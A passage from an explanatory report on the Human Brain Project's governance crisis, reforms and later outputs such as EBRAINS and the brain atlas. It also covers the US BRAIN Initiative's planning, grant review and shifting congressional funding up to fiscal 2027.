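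Robert Madelin, who headed the Commission's digital department, answered the letter on 18 July. He was "pretty confident" that the evaluation already under way would lead to a satisfactory solution and so release the money set aside for the next phase. But he also wrote that the exact scope of the project was "a matter for the project itself", which in practice left it to the three people who had just narrowed it. The letter's organisers welcomed his remark about the money and asked how the evaluation would meet the standards they had set out, in a statement reproduced by Picciano (2014) in *Neuroscience*. In September the Commission's experts recommended bringing neuroscience back into the project, according to the bioethics news service Gènéthique.

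### Three ways out, and the comparison with the genome

Frégnac and Laurent published their essay on 4 September. Both had initially joined the HBP, and Laurent had signed the letter. They thought the crisis came mainly from confusion about the purpose of neuroscience in the project. The organisers had recruited well-known laboratories for their credibility and data, and were now pushing them out. The remaining project looked to them like an expensive database project and an enlarged Blue Brain. They also worried that some partners had not seen the 180-page draft of the next agreement, and that few knew of a plan for a private Swiss foundation to profit from the results.

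They proposed three options:

1. Take neuroscience out of the HBP, give it a new name and run it purely as a technology project.
2. Split it, with one body for the computing and a new, independent one to fund research on the brain.
3. Restore experimental neuroscience within the HBP, with funding and review on terms that scientists would accept.

They called the third option the hardest, and the HBP tried it. The second would have dealt more directly with the problem they had identified, because computing and neuroscience would no longer have competed for one budget under the same leaders. But it would have meant reopening a flagship the Commission had only just launched.

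Supporters of the HBP pointed out that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA, and that those critics had turned out to be wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technical problems.

Their reply is convincing about simulation. Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, so the genome project's managers could always say how much they had read, and a second laboratory could check a stretch by reading it again. Nobody could have said how much of a simulated brain was finished. The reply is less convincing about the HBP's databases and computing services, since engineers can specify what a database should do and test whether it does it. The HBP would have been much easier to defend if its leaders had promised only databases and computing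 services.

The comparison with the genome project is also weak because people remember that project's critics for being wrong and mostly forget the projects whose critics were right. Even if the two projects' scientific goals had been perfectly parallel, that would not have justified letting board members vote on money for their own laboratories.

Frackowiak had also called the HBP "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent objected that CERN's members share large instruments for collecting data and testing hypotheses. The HBP's supercomputers were shared too, but they could not collect the brain data that its models lacked.

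### The mediation

The HBP's board of directors began a mediation in September 2014, the month Philippe Gillet of EPFL became its president. Swissinfo reported that Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, would be the mediator and was to finish by the end of the year. Marquardt had ties to the project, because Jülich ran one of its supercomputers. His committee had 27 members from inside and outside the HBP, including Dayan.

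The committee published its report in March 2015, on the 19th according to Research Professional News. Some accounts, including the project's own slides and the later assessment by Pipa and colleagues, give March 2014, but this must be a misprint because the report would then predate the letter. Scientific American reported that all but two of the members agreed with the critics "almost point by point". This is strong support for the critics, since the committee included HBP members and its chair headed a partner institute.

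The mediators found that the HBP had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result. Pouget said they had also judged the simulation effort "non-credible". Besides more open governance, they made six main recommendations about the science:

1. Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could reach in the time it had.
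2. Concentrate on fewer activities.
3. Develop models that cover different scales of the brain and complement one another, together with the computing platforms to run them.
4. Make cognitive and systems neuroscience part of the project. (Systems neuroscience studies how circuits of neurons work together.)
5. Spend part of the budget on open calls for research from outside.
6. Describe the project's mission and objectives clearly and honestly.

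These recommendations were sensible but hard to carry out together. The fourth and fifth would add research, although the second was for the project to do less. According to Research Professional News, the mediators also warned that EU funding was shrinking and that national agencies were reluctant to become partners. To follow all six, the HBP would have had to cut something large, and its biggest commitments were the platforms that the Commission was paying it to build.

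The Commission published its own review in early March. Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP* reported that the 19 reviewers expected the HBP's computing tools to speed up neuroscience. But they also called for "important corrective actions", and Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* reported that the HBP had until June to make reforms. The project's slides describe this simply as a "positive review". Scientific American wrote that the Commission kept the reviewers' names from the public, although the signatories had asked it to disclose them.

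### What changed, and what did not

The board voted to disband the executive committee on 26 February 2015, shortly before the Commission's review and three weeks before the mediation report (*Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, Physics Today, 2015). The timing suggests that the board was responding to the protest and to what it expected the two reports to contain. Scientific American doubted that the reorganisation would have happened without the revolt, and noted that the Commission had not raised governance problems until the letter appeared.

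*The Human Brain Project* (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, 2016), written by members of the project, describes the new structure and acknowledges that critics had found too few checks and balances in the old one.

| | Until early 2015 | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | Board of directors, controlled by Markram and two colleagues | Stakeholder Board, with one representative per member country |
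| Daily management | Three-person executive committee | At first the 22-member board of directors, later a Directorate |
| Scientific plans | Executive committee | Science and Infrastructure Board |
| Money for groups in the project | Board members voted on funding for their own projects | Every group reapplies every two years |
| Coordination | EPFL | EPFL, until a new international legal entity could take over |

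Giving each country a seat made the HBP more like CERN, whose member states govern it jointly. It also gave national governments, which were supposed to pay for many of the partnering projects, a say in how the HBP was run. The legal entity took longer; the HBP was planning it in 2015, and in November 2016 Amunts and colleagues still expected it "soon".

The HBP brought back cognitive neuroscience, which it had cut, through an open competition. It published the call in May 2015 and chose four projects in September. The Human Brain Project's *Guide for Applicants* (2015) gives a planned budget of €8.9 million over two years for the whole subproject, a tenth of the €89 million core budget for the period, with at most €2 million for each project. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* notes that the money had previously been reserved for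 insiders. The competition did not affect the rest of the core budget.

On 30 October 2015 the Commission signed an agreement to fund the project until at least 2019, provided it passed further reviews. In Science|Business's *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*, Dayan said the HBP had adopted a substantial part of the mediators' advice on governance but only a "comparatively minor-to-modest fraction" of their advice on science. Pouget welcomed the return of cognitive neuroscience, but could not tell from the agreement whether the HBP would rethink its simulations. Katrin Amunts, a neuroanatomist at Jülich who helped lead the subproject on human brain data, was more positive. She said the project had tightened its focus by choosing to start with a few brain functions, such as memory and visual processing.

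Pipa and colleagues write that the consortium "responded in full" to the recommendations. They were looking back from 2024, after the project had spent years bringing its modelling and cognitive research closer together, so some of what Dayan found missing in 2015 may have come later. Dayan's account is the better source on the reform itself, because he had helped write the recommendations and compared them with the agreement within days of its signing.

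Markram lost his place in the executive leadership. Ebell said that by the autumn of 2015 Markram had stopped attending internal meetings and management had told him not to speak to the press. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, Amunts became scientific director in 2016 and stayed until the project ended in 2023. She came from brain mapping rather than from Blue Brain. André Syrota later chaired the Stakeholder Board.

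The boycott does not seem to have lasted, at least not on a large scale. The HBP counted six partnering projects in September 2015, and Amunts and colleagues counted about 120 a year later. But they also wrote that partner money was harder to attract for the infrastructure than for research. In the end, the partners brought in only about two-fifths of what the plan required. The protest may have caused some of the shortfall. National agencies' reluctance would also explain much of it, and nobody has shown how much each contributed.

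### The Graphene Flagship as a comparison

The Graphene Flagship is the nearest thing to a control for the HBP. The same secret jury chose it in the same contest, and it had the same headline budget and reliance on partners' money, but by 2015 it had caused hardly any controversy. So these features cannot have caused the revolt on their own, though they may have made it more likely.

The Graphene flagship was governed differently from the Human Brain Project. All the leaders of Graphene's subprojects sat on its executive board, and Scientific American described it as an open network that Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden coordinated only loosely. Its goal was also different. Its members wanted to find commercial uses for a material that already existed, which gave companies a reason to join and left less room for argument about the project's purpose. A comparison of only two flagships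 cannot separate the effect of the board from the effect of the goal.

The HBP's crisis suggests that its vague goal and its governance both mattered. The goal was vague enough for the leaders to drop cognitive neuroscience and still claim to be building what they had promised, and the governance allowed three people to do so against the wishes of the scientists affected. A board like Graphene's would probably have stopped them, since Dehaene would have had a vote and other subproject leaders might have feared being next. But such a board would also have struggled to close a weak subproject, and the mediators wanted the HBP to do fewer things. Graphene's wider board may have helped prevent conflict in its first two years, but that is not evidence that it chose better research.

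## What the Human Brain Project delivered after its reform

After 2015 the HBP's new leaders concentrated on building shared infrastructure rather than on simulating a human brain.

### From six platforms to EBRAINS

In 2016 the HBP opened the six platforms its first grant had called for. Amunts told Scientific American that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. This hindered the work the mediators had recommended, because a model that joins several scales of the brain may need data from one platform and software from another.

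The HBP's managers set up co-design projects, in which neuroscientists and engineers decided together what a tool had to do before anyone built it. In the last phase, from 2020 to 2023, they joined the platforms into EBRAINS, an online service they had launched in 2019. Teams began to share data standards, and some regrouped around scientific problems instead of disciplines. A researcher can find a dataset in the EBRAINS catalogue, see which part of the brain it comes from, load it into a model and run the model on a European supercomputer. By the end of the HBP, the service had about 160 compatible tools and just over 1,000 datasets.

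The computing centres also changed their plans. According to the Human Brain Project's closing report, they gave neuroscientists two pilot supercomputers in 2016 and soon learned that these users needed huge machines less than they needed storage and cloud services linked to interactive computers. The centres built a shared network called Fenix to meet these needs. Only a handful of neuroscience projects had supercomputer time when the HBP began, and Fenix later gave it to about a hundred.

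Detailed simulation continued on a smaller scale. HBP researchers built a model of CA1, part of the hippocampus, with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. An algorithm generated the model from microscope images, so most of its wiring must be inferred, as in the 2015 rat model. Pipa and colleagues write that simulations at this level still need more computing power than most researchers can get. Much of the HBP's later modelling used one set of equations per brain region instead.

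### An atlas made from sliced brains

Anatomists divide the brain into areas by how its cells are packed and layered, because areas that look different under a microscope usually have different functions. An ordinary MRI scan of a living person does not show the borders between these areas, but the HBP's human brain atlas lets researchers estimate where they are.

Amunts's group at Jülich cut the brains of people who had died into sections 0.02 millimetres thick. They stained the cell bodies, photographed each section and had a computer reassemble the images in three dimensions. They then marked the borders between brain areas, where the pattern of cells changes. Since the borders differ from person to person, they did this in several brains, fitted the brains to a common template and worked out how often each point fell inside a given area. A point that lies inside the area in seven brains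 out of ten has a probability of 70% on the map. A researcher who sees unusual activity at that point in a patient's scan can tell which area it probably belongs to, and how sure to be.

The atlas has more than 200 of these maps, and the HBP says most of the areas had never been described before. The new areas include six in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The team added the paths of nerve fibres, taken from scans of 78 people, and linked the maps to the Allen Institute's data on gene activity. Users can also view BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's entire brain in nearly single-cell detail.

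One study of depression shows how the maps can help researchers find exactly where to look in the brain. The researchers compared scans of the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain, in 73 patients and 73 healthy people. The maps divide the frontal pole into two areas that can't be separated using the scans alone. The groups differed most in the inner area on the left, where patients had less tissue. Without the maps, the researchers might have averaged the two areas together and missed that difference. The comparison can't show whether the loss of tissue causes depression or results from it.

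The HBP deserves only part of the credit. Amunts and her colleagues published BigBrain in June 2013, four months before the project began, and had already been mapping areas this way for years. The atlas does not show which neuron connects to which, so it could not have filled the largest gap in the data for a detailed simulation.

### Two computers modelled on neurons

A supercomputer typically takes several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of neurons. At five minutes per simulated second, simulating a day of learning would take 300 days. The HBP supported two machines that avoid this delay by imitating the way neurons work.

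SpiNNaker, designed at the University of Manchester, has a very large number of small processors of the kind found in mobile phones. Each one calculates the voltages of a group of model neurons and sends their spikes to other processors as short messages. SpiNNaker updates the neurons every millisecond and runs at the same speed as a real brain, which makes it suitable for controlling a robot.

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with a small electronic circuit instead of calculating its voltage. The circuit's own voltage rises and falls much as a cell's does, but about 10,000 times faster, so a day of brain activity takes less than nine seconds. BrainScaleS is less flexible than SpiNNaker, where programmers can change a neuron's equation in software. BrainScaleS users are limited to what the circuits can do and have to correct for small differences between them.

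The best test of speed used a Jülich model of a small patch of cortex, which several HBP groups tried to run in real time on different hardware. SpiNNaker did it first, in 2020. Supercomputers and graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, later did too, though with much newer technology. Pipa and colleagues count this as a success for SpiNNaker, and it was an impressive result for old chips. But by the end of the project, nobody needed a brain-inspired computer to run this model in real time.

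Both machines came out of earlier projects, but the HBP paid for much of the software that let outsiders use them and for a second generation of chips. SpiNNcloud Systems, a spin-off from the Technical University of Dresden, sells the new version of SpiNNaker and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon. The pilots show interest in the product, but they are not evidence that either company relies on it.

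### Finding where a seizure starts

Drugs do not stop seizures in roughly a third of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. To find that tissue, they implant thin electrodes that record seizures from inside the brain. But the electrodes reach only some regions, so a seizure may have started in a region with no electrode and spread to the first one that detects it.

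Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University and a member of the HBP's board, leads a group that uses a model of the patient's brain to work backwards from the recordings:

1. They take the shape of the brain's regions from an MRI scan, and the connections between regions from a second scan, which traces the nerve fibres.
2. They give every region a set of equations that can produce a seizure. In models of this kind, a very excitable region can start a seizure by itself, while a less excitable one joins in only when its neighbours drive it.
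3. They simulate seizures and compare them with the ones the electrodes recorded.
4. They search for the settings that best explain the recordings.

The last step uses Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

Here x stands for the unknown settings, including how excitable each region is, and y for the recordings. p(x) is how plausible the settings were beforehand, and p(y | x) is how probable the recordings would be if the settings were right. Their product is proportional to p(x | y), the plausibility of the settings after seeing the recordings. The regions most likely to start seizures by themselves are the model's estimate of the origin. The team can then remove a region from the model and see whether the simulated seizures stop.

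Different model settings can produce similar seizures, the same problem that Prinz, Bucher and Marder found in the crab's stomach circuit. The Bayesian method at least reveals this, since it gives a range of plausible settings instead of a single best fit. But even a model that closely matches the recordings may point to the wrong tissue. The test is whether more patients stop having seizures when their surgeons use the model.

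Jirsa and his colleagues began EPINOV, a clinical trial of the method, in June 2019. Scientific American reported in August 2023 that they had recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals (Pipa and colleagues give 13 hospitals). Pipa and colleagues write that the trial had validated the method, but their next sentence says they expected its results within months. Only the second statement can have been right when they finished the report in July 2024. They were therefore praising a promising method that had reached a large trial, which is more than most brain models achieve.

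The epilepsy work was not in the original plan, and Pipa and colleagues call personalised modelling an "unforeseen" advance. It used simple region-level models rather than the detailed ones the HBP was famous for. Its software, The Virtual Brain, dates from around the time the project began. A narrower HBP that had stuck to its founder's method might never have supported the epilepsy work.

### What the Commission's panel counted

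The Commission appointed Pipa and his four co-authors, all outside experts, to assess the project's full ten years. Four worked at universities, in neuroinformatics, psychology, neuroscience and bioengineering, and the fifth worked at a neurotechnology company. They reached their conclusions by consensus, with help from Commission officials. All five had helped review the HBP before, so they knew it well but were partly judging work they had already reviewed. They relied on the project's own reports and brochures, earlier reviews, policy documents and interviews. The three interviewees they name, Amunts, Jan Bjaalie and Steve Furber, all belonged to the HBP.

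| Measure | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 3,137, of which 2,252 were journal articles | How many the same scientists would have written with other grants |
| Patents | 92 filed, 12 granted | Whether anyone uses them; the 12 cover only nine inventions, some patented in several places |
| New companies | 12 | Whether they will last; the panel's list marks two as "key user only" |
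| Performance targets | 9 of 15 exceeded | Whether the targets were hard, as the HBP set them itself |
| EBRAINS users, September 2023 | 8,475 returning users at 1,491 institutions | How often they came back, and what they did there |

These counts show that the project was active and that people signed up for its services, but not how much it added. Dividing the HBP's €607 million by its journal articles gives about €270,000 each, but judging that figure requires an estimate of what the same money would have bought as ordinary grants. The money also paid for computers and software, and many of the articles probably had other funders too. A fair comparison would need similar scientists who did not get HBP money, and the panel had no such group. Pipa and colleagues say they could not compare the HBP's patents with those of other brain programmes because the others had not published the data.

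The user figures are a little more informative. Pipa and colleagues warn that they may be biased because they do not separate out people who logged in only once, and that an exact assessment would need the number of users from outside the consortium. But the HBP had 155 core partners and 33 associated organisations. Even if all of them used EBRAINS, about 1,300 of the 1,491 institutions must have been outside the project, although some of these may have had a single user who logged in only once.

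The panel's verdict was very favourable, and EBRAINS described it as "strongly positive". The chapters are more critical than the summary. Pipa and colleagues write that the early research on cognition produced no major breakthroughs, and that some later studies had no clear connection to the rest of the project. They found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with few of its results available on EBRAINS, and could not see how the robotics work related to EBRAINS at all. Few people used the hospital data-sharing platform, which the HBP had been developing since its first years.

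### Fragments of a brain

Frégnac made much the same complaint a year earlier, as the HBP was ending. He was still a member, nine years after he and Laurent had attacked the project in *Nature*. He called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like" and told *Scientific American*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who had left the HBP after signing the open letter, said he would expect a ten-year project to produce a conceptual breakthrough, and that the HBP had produced none. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, thought the HBP had wasted its size because it had no list of important questions it could realistically answer.

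The HBP's defenders mostly did not deny the fragmentation. Amunts said that a project this large has to learn as it goes, and Jirsa said that the robotics group still had "zero link" to the more clinical researchers. They argued that EBRAINS would let other scientists put the pieces together. Jirsa said he could not have done the EPINOV trial without it. This is hard to take literally, since the trial began the year EBRAINS launched, but he may have meant the HBP's computing and data services more generally. John Ngai, who directs the NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative, also thought EBRAINS was valuable and said that similar platforms elsewhere lacked its scale. He had no stake in the HBP, but he runs a large programme that builds tools, so he had a reason to defend such programmes.

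Wolf was right that the HBP produced no new theory of how the brain works, and even the Commission's panel did not claim that it had. In 2012 the consortium promised technical foundations that were meant to lead to "a new understanding of the brain", so its leaders had little reason to object when people asked for one.

Hansel's criticism is harder to answer. Ngai argued that large programmes can reasonably collect data without testing a hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, but somebody still has to decide which data to collect first. The atlas had a clear purpose and made steady progress, while the research on cognition changed direction in 2014 and again after the mediation. The HBP's better results came from groups that joined already knowing what they wanted to build, and its main contribution was money, computers and a place to share their work.

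### EBRAINS since 2023

In March 2023, six months before the HBP ended, the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the call in June after negotiating with the HBP. EBRAINS got the €38 million on its second attempt. The money funds a project with 59 partner institutions in 16 countries, which began in January 2024 and runs until the end of 2026. The Commission is providing nearly €13 million a year, compared with about €43 million a year in the HBP's last phase.

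By 2026 the platform listed more than 280 tools, some of them built by outsiders. The Scientist's *EBRAINS Crowdsources the Future of European Neuroscience* (2026) describes how researchers use them. Ingvilde Bjerke of Pennsylvania State University adapts atlases of adult brains to younger ones. She likes that she can load the results directly into the platform's analysis software, but would also like to see how often people download the data she shares. Simon McMullan of Macquarie University helped to write one of the tools, but accesses the others through an American portal funded by the NIH. He did not think EBRAINS had made data sharing work smoothly yet. Alper Yegenoglu of Paderborn University said that moving from a simulation of chemistry to one of a whole brain still takes a lot of effort, a problem the six platforms of 2016 also had.

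According to CORDIS, EBRAINS is funded by fees from the members of its eleven national nodes and by EU projects. The Commission has offered another €32 million. The European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition* gives the timetable: applications by 16 June 2026, decisions in October, contracts in February 2027 and a start in June 2027. Even if the bid succeeds, EBRAINS will need an extension or other money for the first five months of 2027. It has received a separate €1.4 million grant for the 18 months from June 2026, but this is for planning its legal form and long-term finances, not for running the service. The plan is for EBRAINS to become a consortium of countries with binding commitments and begin full operation in 2029. Jirsa told The Scientist that the Commission was offering calls for funding only until 2029.

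The Commission wants the platform to be more than a service for academics. CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health* sets out the terms of the €32 million call, which include attracting industrial users, training new AI models on brain data and offering services that go beyond "limited pilot phases or academic prototypes". Neuroscientists are less sure about these priorities. In Munich in May 2026, participants debated about 140 proposals for the platform's next decade and split roughly in half over whether to put medical applications or basic research first. Some asked whether EBRAINS should be a cathedral, with one highly visible purpose, or a bazaar that supports many small ones. Jirsa answered that it had to be both, which leaves EBRAINS open to the objection that Hansel had raised against the HBP.

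## How the BRAIN Initiative chooses projects and gets its money

The HBP's leaders won their funding with a plan they had already written. When Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, nobody had decided what it should fund, so the NIH spent the next 14 months asking neuroscientists.

### A plan written after the announcement

The NIH gave the job to a working group of 15 outside scientists, co-chaired by Bargmann and Newsome. The members included Donoghue, who had welcomed the initiative, and Marder, who had co-written the study of crab circuits. Officials from the NIH, DARPA, the NSF and the Food and Drug Administration also took part.

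Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015) describe how the group worked in *The BRAIN Initiative*. In the summer of 2013, the group held four workshops, on molecular methods, large-scale recording and anatomy, theory and data analysis, and human neuroscience, and the public could comment at each one. In September it published a preliminary list of priorities so that the NIH could write its first funding calls, and in November it took questions at an open meeting during the Society for Neuroscience's annual conference. Jorgenson and colleagues write that the scientific community "embraced" the list. They wrote the list themselves, so their account is not independent, but American neuroscientists organised no protest like the open letter against the HBP.

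The group finished in June 2014. Its final report, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), has seven priorities:

1. Identify the brain's types of cell and find ways to reach each of them.
2. Map the connections between neurons, from single synapses to the whole brain.
3. Record the activity of complete networks of neurons.
4. Switch neurons on and off to test which activity causes which behaviour.
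5. Develop theories and methods of data analysis.
6. Study the human brain directly, for example in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.
7. Combine all of this to explain how patterns of activity become thought, emotion and action.

The group set timetables and deliverables for its two five-year phases, the first mainly for building tools and the second mainly for using them. For example, it expected researchers, within about ten years, to trace the first key areas of human brain tissue cell by cell and to show that a treatment could target one chosen type of human cell. Tracing neurons through electron microscope images took far longer than making the images, so the group asked for better tracing software as well as faster microscopes.

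Its members admitted they had not done a detailed cost analysis. They looked at what similar programmes had cost and recommended that the NIH raise its spending to $400 million a year by 2020 and then spend $500 million a year.

### Fears of hype and of lost grants

Some neuroscientists feared in 2013 that the initiative would promise too much. In his State of the Union address that February, Obama had linked mapping the brain to finding answers to Alzheimer's disease, which new instruments could not supply by themselves. The working group was more careful about disease, and wrote only that new treatments were likely in the longer term. But it called the initiative's most important outcome a "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", a promise as large as any in the HBP's proposal. That promise mattered less in the American programme because a grant for a better electrode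 did not depend on it.

Vul's worry that the initiative would take money from individual investigators had some basis, since part of its budget comes from the same institutes that fund ordinary grants. The NIH awarded $46 million for the initiative in fiscal year 2014, out of a total budget of about $30 billion, and in 2026 the initiative still received less than 1% of the NIH's money. Much of its money also went to investigators who proposed their own projects, though on topics the NIH had chosen. Nobody can say how many of these investigators would have won ordinary grants instead.

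### The review of 2019

The working group expected parts of its plan to become outdated within several years. In 2018 the NIH asked a second group, led by Catherine Dulac of Harvard and John Maunsell of the University of Chicago, to review the plan before the second phase began. The second group's 2019 report, known as BRAIN 2.0, kept the seven priorities and suggested changes within them.

It also proposed a few projects too large for any single laboratory, including an atlas of human brain cells, a map of the connections in a mouse brain, and tools for reaching particular cell types in several species. The NIH later set up large programmes in all three areas, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* lists them among the initiative's priorities. This brought the American programme a little closer to the HBP, because laboratories that contribute to one atlas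 have to agree on methods and data formats, although teams still had to compete for their places.

### From a funding call to an award

On 31 August 2026 the NIH published a call for what it named the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), it offered around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who would coordinate closely and share their work. An application to a call like this normally goes through these steps:

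1. The researchers write a proposal, and their university submits it by the deadline.
2. NIH staff assemble a panel of scientists from outside the agency. Anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a recent collaborator of the applicants, has to stay out of the review of that application.
3. The panel discusses the stronger applications, and each member scores them from 1 (best) to 9. The NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 2.3 becomes a score of 23.
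4. NIH staff rank the applications with good scores by how well they fit the agency's priorities.
5. An advisory council of scientists and members of the public carries out a second review, and the director of an NIH institute makes the final decision.
6. The NIH sends the winners a Notice of Award. Until then nothing is certain, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative warns applicants not to treat a good score as a promise.

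Unlike the HBP's early board members, NIH reviewers can't score their own applications, though they work in the same field as the applicants and may apply themselves the next year. The scientists who wrote BRAIN 2025 also ran laboratories that could compete for the money, but they had no vote on individual grants. An applicant who loses can revise the proposal or answer another call, whereas a laboratory that the HBP's leaders dropped had little chance of a place elsewhere in the core project.

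The NIH's grant holders do not have to contribute to a common model, either, so if a new kind of microscope fails, a group working on electrodes can carry on. The planners intended this. Jorgenson and colleagues expected discoveries to be made by small groups in hundreds of laboratories, "not by a central planning committee", and wanted to identify promising problems without telling anyone how to solve them. But the NIH still decides which topics to advertise, so a scientist with an excellent idea on another topic has to look for money elsewhere. After the panel has finished, NIH staff also decide which of the good applications matter most.

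The last steps in choosing projects have been changing across the NIH. According to *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026), an opinion article in The Scientist, many institutes used to rely on paylines, cutoff scores that largely determined which applications they funded. In November 2025 the NIH abolished paylines and told the institutes to consider geographic balance and how much NIH money each applicant already had. This change gives officials more discretion and makes the result harder for applicants to predict.

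The NIH is also moving most new grants to multi-year funding, in which it pays for several years of a project up front. A five-year grant of $1 million a year would take $5 million from a single year's budget instead of $1 million. The recipient would be safe from later cuts, but the NIH could fund fewer new grants that year.

Applicants to the Circuits Program had only 38 days to apply. "A month is crazy," one former recipient told The Transmitter. The call required at least three investigators, so the short deadline gave teams that already worked together a clear advantage over people who still needed to find partners.

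### Two streams of money

The BRAIN Initiative was due to receive its first money, including about $40 million from the NIH, in the US fiscal year 2014, which began on 1 October 2013. The federal government shut down that day. Popular Science's *The Government Shutdown Has Halted Obama’s $100M BRAIN Initiative* (2013) reported that a long shutdown would put the start of the project at risk. The shutdown ended after 16 days, and the grants went out later in the fiscal year.

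At first Congress funded the initiative only through the yearly budgets of the NIH institutes, ten of which now take part. In 2016 it supplemented this base funding through the 21st Century Cures Act, which set aside extra money for a few medical research programmes. The act fixed the amount for each year from 2017 to 2026 in advance, and the amounts varied greatly.

| Fiscal year | Base funding ($ million) | Cures Act money ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
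|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 40 planned, 46 awarded | none | 46 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 the Cures Act money rose by $298 million, but Congress cut the base funding by $238 million, so the initiative gained only $60 million. Congress was mostly using the supplement to replace ordinary funding, which freed $238 million for other spending.

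The trouble came a year later, when the Cures Act money fell by $278 million and Congress left the base funding where it was:

- change in 2023: +298 − 238 = +60
- change in 2024: −278 + 0 = −278

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by $278 million from $680 million, a cut of about 41%, which the initiative rounds to 40%. If Congress had restored the $238 million of base funding in 2024, the budget would have been $640 million, a cut of only 6%.

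The Cures Act schedule would have caused a sharp drop even if Congress had never cut the base. The initiative would then have received $918 million in 2023 and $640 million in 2024, a fall of 30% but still more than in 2022. It actually received $218 million less in 2024 than in 2022. Everyone involved could see the drop coming, because Congress had written the yearly Cures Act amounts into law eight years earlier.

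Cuts like this fall mainly on new applicants, whose proposals can fail for lack of money even if reviewers find no fault with them. The NIH has usually paid its grants in yearly instalments, so part of each budget is already promised to existing projects. If those projects had been due 60% of the initiative's 2023 budget, they would have used up the entire 2024 budget. Ngai, the initiative's director at the NIH, wrote that it was choosing projects in a way that would least disrupt the field's momentum. But The Transmitter reported that some researchers received emails saying that the grants they had applied for were no longer available, and that more recent proposals were also unlikely to succeed.

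The budget fell by another 20% in 2025, to less than half its 2023 level. Even so, Congress gave the initiative an average of $506 million a year from 2022 to 2025, close to the $500 million the working group had recommended. But the group had also asked for a "sustained, decade-long commitment" that would attract scientists from other fields. That average would do little to reassure a physicist considering a move into neuroscience who had seen the budget fall by more than half in two years.

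Congress added $4 million to the base for 2026, and the Cures Act provided its final $195 million. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports a total of $429 million, which was a third higher than in 2025. Trump signed the budget on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

### The road map of 2025

In November 2025, while that budget was still undecided, the BRAIN Initiative published a road map for its next ten years. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists its four priorities:

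- joining up the initiative's databases;
- developing treatments that act on particular brain circuits;
- applying knowledge and tools from animals to humans;
- NeuroAI, which uses AI to study neural circuits and what researchers learn about circuits to improve AI.

Outside scientists had led the working groups behind BRAIN 2025 and BRAIN 2.0. This time Ngai surveyed about 100 researchers who worked for the initiative in some capacity, asking them to "dream big", and then showed their combined answers to outside scientists for comment. The survey was probably quicker than 14 months of workshops and drew on people who knew the programmes well, but people who work for a programme are less likely to suggest closing parts of it. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, called the document thoughtful but said it was vague about how the initiative would reach its goals and didn't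 "give you something to argue with".

He also doubted that the NIH could add much to NeuroAI when companies were already investing heavily in it. The database goal is easier to defend. Ngai said the initiative had collected nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) of data in nine unconnected repositories. This is partly a result of funding many independent projects, since each group can choose a system that suits its data. The HBP had a similar problem with its six platforms, even though a single consortium had built them.

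Joshua Sanes of Harvard and Marder, who both helped write BRAIN 2025, were among those who doubted that the initiative could carry out the new plan. Sanes liked the plan's emphasis on human studies, but guessed that researchers in the United States would not reach its goals within ten years if politics did not change. Marder said that many of her colleagues were struggling to keep their laboratories open, and that planning ten years ahead might be wasted effort when nobody knew what would happen to research funding the next year.

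The initiative was also losing its leaders. The directors of the NIH's mental health institute and its neurological disorders and stroke institute run it jointly. The mental health institute had had only an acting director since June 2024, and at the end of 2025 the Trump administration removed Walter Koroshetz, the director of the neurological institute. Sanes feared that political appointees would replace scientists across the health agencies and that scientific merit would count for less in grant decisions.

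### Fiscal 2027, without the Cures Act

The Cures Act money ended with fiscal 2026. If Congress keeps the base at $234 million and adds nothing to it, the initiative will lose 45% of its budget, a steeper fall than in 2024. That would leave it with about a third of its 2023 budget.

Trump asked Congress to cut the NIH as a whole by 11%. The House Appropriations Committee instead approved $47.3 billion in June 2026, $100 million more than the year before, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The committee's Democrats note that the bill has no Cures Act money. It is less clear whether the committee replaced that money for the BRAIN Initiative. COSSA shows level funding for the mental health institute and $62 million more for the neurological one, but does not list either institute's BRAIN money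 separately. If the 2026 totals included the Cures Act supplement, keeping them level would mean that the committee had replaced it.

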